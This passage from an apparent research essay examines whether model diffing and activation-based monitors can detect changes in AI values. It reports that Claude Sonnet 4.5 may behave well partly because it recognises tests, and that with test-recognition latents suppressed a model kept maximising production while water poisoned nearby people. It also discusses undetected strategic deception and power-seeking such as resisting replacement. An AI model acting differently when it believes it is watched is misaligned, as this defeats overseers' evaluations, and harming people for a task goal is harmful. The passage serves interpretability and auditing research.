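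This matters because Sonnet 4.5 behaved better on such tests than earlier models did. Training might have improved its values or made it better at recognising tests, where it behaves well. The diff somewhat supports the first explanation, since latents for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs had become less active.

To investigate the second, Anthropic steered the model away from ten latents and four other directions related to fiction or testing. This could increase misbehaviour, especially compliance with harmful requests. In one scenario set at an industrial site, the unsteered model said it was probably in a test and refused to take part. When Anthropic suppressed the latent for fake or suspicious content, the model kept maximising production after learning that contaminated water was poisoning people nearby.

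Even under this steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains some but not all of the improvement. The researchers also checked whether the four latents predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from the early checkpoint were misaligned. The latents were only weakly predictive and explained a small part of the variation.

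The Sonnet 4.5 diff did not establish a change in values, but it gave a specific reason to doubt that better test results reflected one. The researchers then tested that reason by intervening. I think this is a more convincing use of diffing than finding a latent with a political name. However, the method was not the only way to find this. Amplifying the difference in next-token scores between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 also made the model mention more often, and earlier in its responses, that it was being tested.

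Later results are harder to interpret. In the Opus 4.5 diff, latents for storytelling became more active on the misconduct scenarios. Anthropic calls the significance of this "unclear" and suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as low-stakes fiction. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

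Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Suppose such training makes a model more willing to admit mistakes in conversation, but not when it is working alone on a software project. A diff on chat transcripts might find a clearly labelled latent that steers well, leading a researcher to conclude that the model had become more honest. Measuring the same latent on transcripts of software work would show whether the change also appears there.

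### Measuring chosen traits directly

Auditors who know which traits concern them don't need a sparse dictionary. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions describing a model that has it and five describing the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They used the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions as the trait's direction.

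They fixed these directions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

shift in a trait = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · trait direction

Nghiem and colleagues then used a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They calibrated it on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At 217 of the 468 test checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of these checkpoints (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the other 251 (about five). In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged the misalignment no later than the behavioural test did. It also outperformed a baseline that used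 SAE features.

The 468 checkpoints are less varied than their number suggests. They come from 36 training runs, and about 156 of the safe ones come from a single dataset that failed to make these models misaligned. The researchers also compared matched harmful and harmless versions of a fourth dataset. Harmless fine-tuning could also move the activations a long way, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished it from harmful fine-tuning.

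Most of the movement was along one axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variance and combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. Movement along this axis doesn't establish that a model's values have changed, because the "harmlessness" direction is only the difference between telling a model to be safe and telling it that it has no safety constraints. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The monitor works because the researchers calibrated it against behaviour, and they warn that it may need recalibration for other models and training methods.

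A few chosen directions can work better than a large dictionary for a known kind of misalignment, but they don't offer a comparable way to discover a trait that nobody thought to look for.

### What an empty diff rules out

An auditor may examine every latent that looks specific to the new version of a chat model and find none related to values. Something close to this happened with Sonnet 4.5, where none of the latents that had changed were for deception or secrecy. Anthropic warns that this doesn't conclusively rule out strategic deception.

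Most diffs examine one layer near the middle of the network, so they can miss a change that arises in a later layer. The crosscoder also leaves part of each activation unexplained (18.3% of the variance in the DFC for Llama and Qwen), and that part could contain a direction that affects behaviour. A small dictionary may lack a latent for a narrow change, which may be why the DFCs with smaller reserved sections missed several of the narrower political latents.

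A value change also might not create a new latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken used earlier researchers' methods to find directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama without a dictionary, then compared them with all 131,072 latents. The closest match for sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.38, so that latent accounts for only about 14% of the direction's squared length (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The closest matches for evil and hallucinating had similarities of 0.35 and 0.26.

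They then translated the sycophancy direction for Qwen by combining ten shared latents, and steering with this combination made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The dictionary could therefore express sycophancy, but only as a mixture of latents that both models have. If fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic, the change might consist of small increases in many shared latents, none of which would appear in a list of model-specific latents.

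A diff shows where the new version departs from the old one, so it can't reveal a fault that both have. For example, a comparison of Qwen3 8B with the DeepSeek model built from the same family would probably classify CCP alignment as shared, and an auditor who read only the differences would miss it. The old version is a useful standard only to the extent that someone has examined its values by other means.

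A diff may also miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that arises once in 10 million tokens appears about ten times in the 100 million tokens used for the DFCs. Ten passages would be enough to label a latent, since the automated labelling used ten, but probably too few for training to form one. DFC training treats a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, and an extra loss term then trains it to reconstruct whatever the active latents have missed. If the behaviour arises at random, it has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of being absent from any given stretch of 10 million tokens. A latent for that behaviour would therefore repeatedly count as dead, and training might give it another use.

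A preference for keeping power might not show up in a model's activations until the model encounters a relevant situation, such as controlling a company's accounts or learning that its developers plan to replace it. Web pages and chat logs contain few such situations. More suitable text would help, but choosing it requires some idea of what to look for.

A value change, by definition, affects many contexts, so it should be easier to find than a backdoor with one rare trigger. Nghiem and colleagues detected emergent misalignment from 115 neutral prompts, and a persona latent in GPT-4o became more active before the misalignment test detected anything. Methods that examine a model's internals may also become more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than previous Claude models could, which leaves less reasoning for people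 to read.

A sceptic would reply that those experiments began with a known kind of misbehaviour, produced by training on deliberately bad examples. Values that matter for safety may make a difference only when a model has an unusual opportunity to act on them, and ordinary text contains few such opportunities. Researchers could stage one to obtain the relevant activations, but this is harder if the model recognises tests.

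I think it is reasonable to expect a diff to show changes in traits that affect everyday conversation, such as sycophancy, provided that it covers shared latents as well as model-specific ones. Scepticism is more justified for power-seeking or loyalty to a third party, because researchers have rarely run diffs on text where such a preference would matter.

Researchers could estimate how often a diff misses value changes by planting such changes in copies of the model and running the same diff on each copy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has changed a model's values, and that the diff gives no false alarms. If the diff had found 18 of 20 planted changes, an empty result would reduce that chance to about 1%. If it had found 4 of 20, the chance would still be about 8%. The planted changes would have to be broad, mixed into ordinary training data and unknown to the people interpreting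 the latents. Otherwise, the test would overstate the diff's sensitivity.
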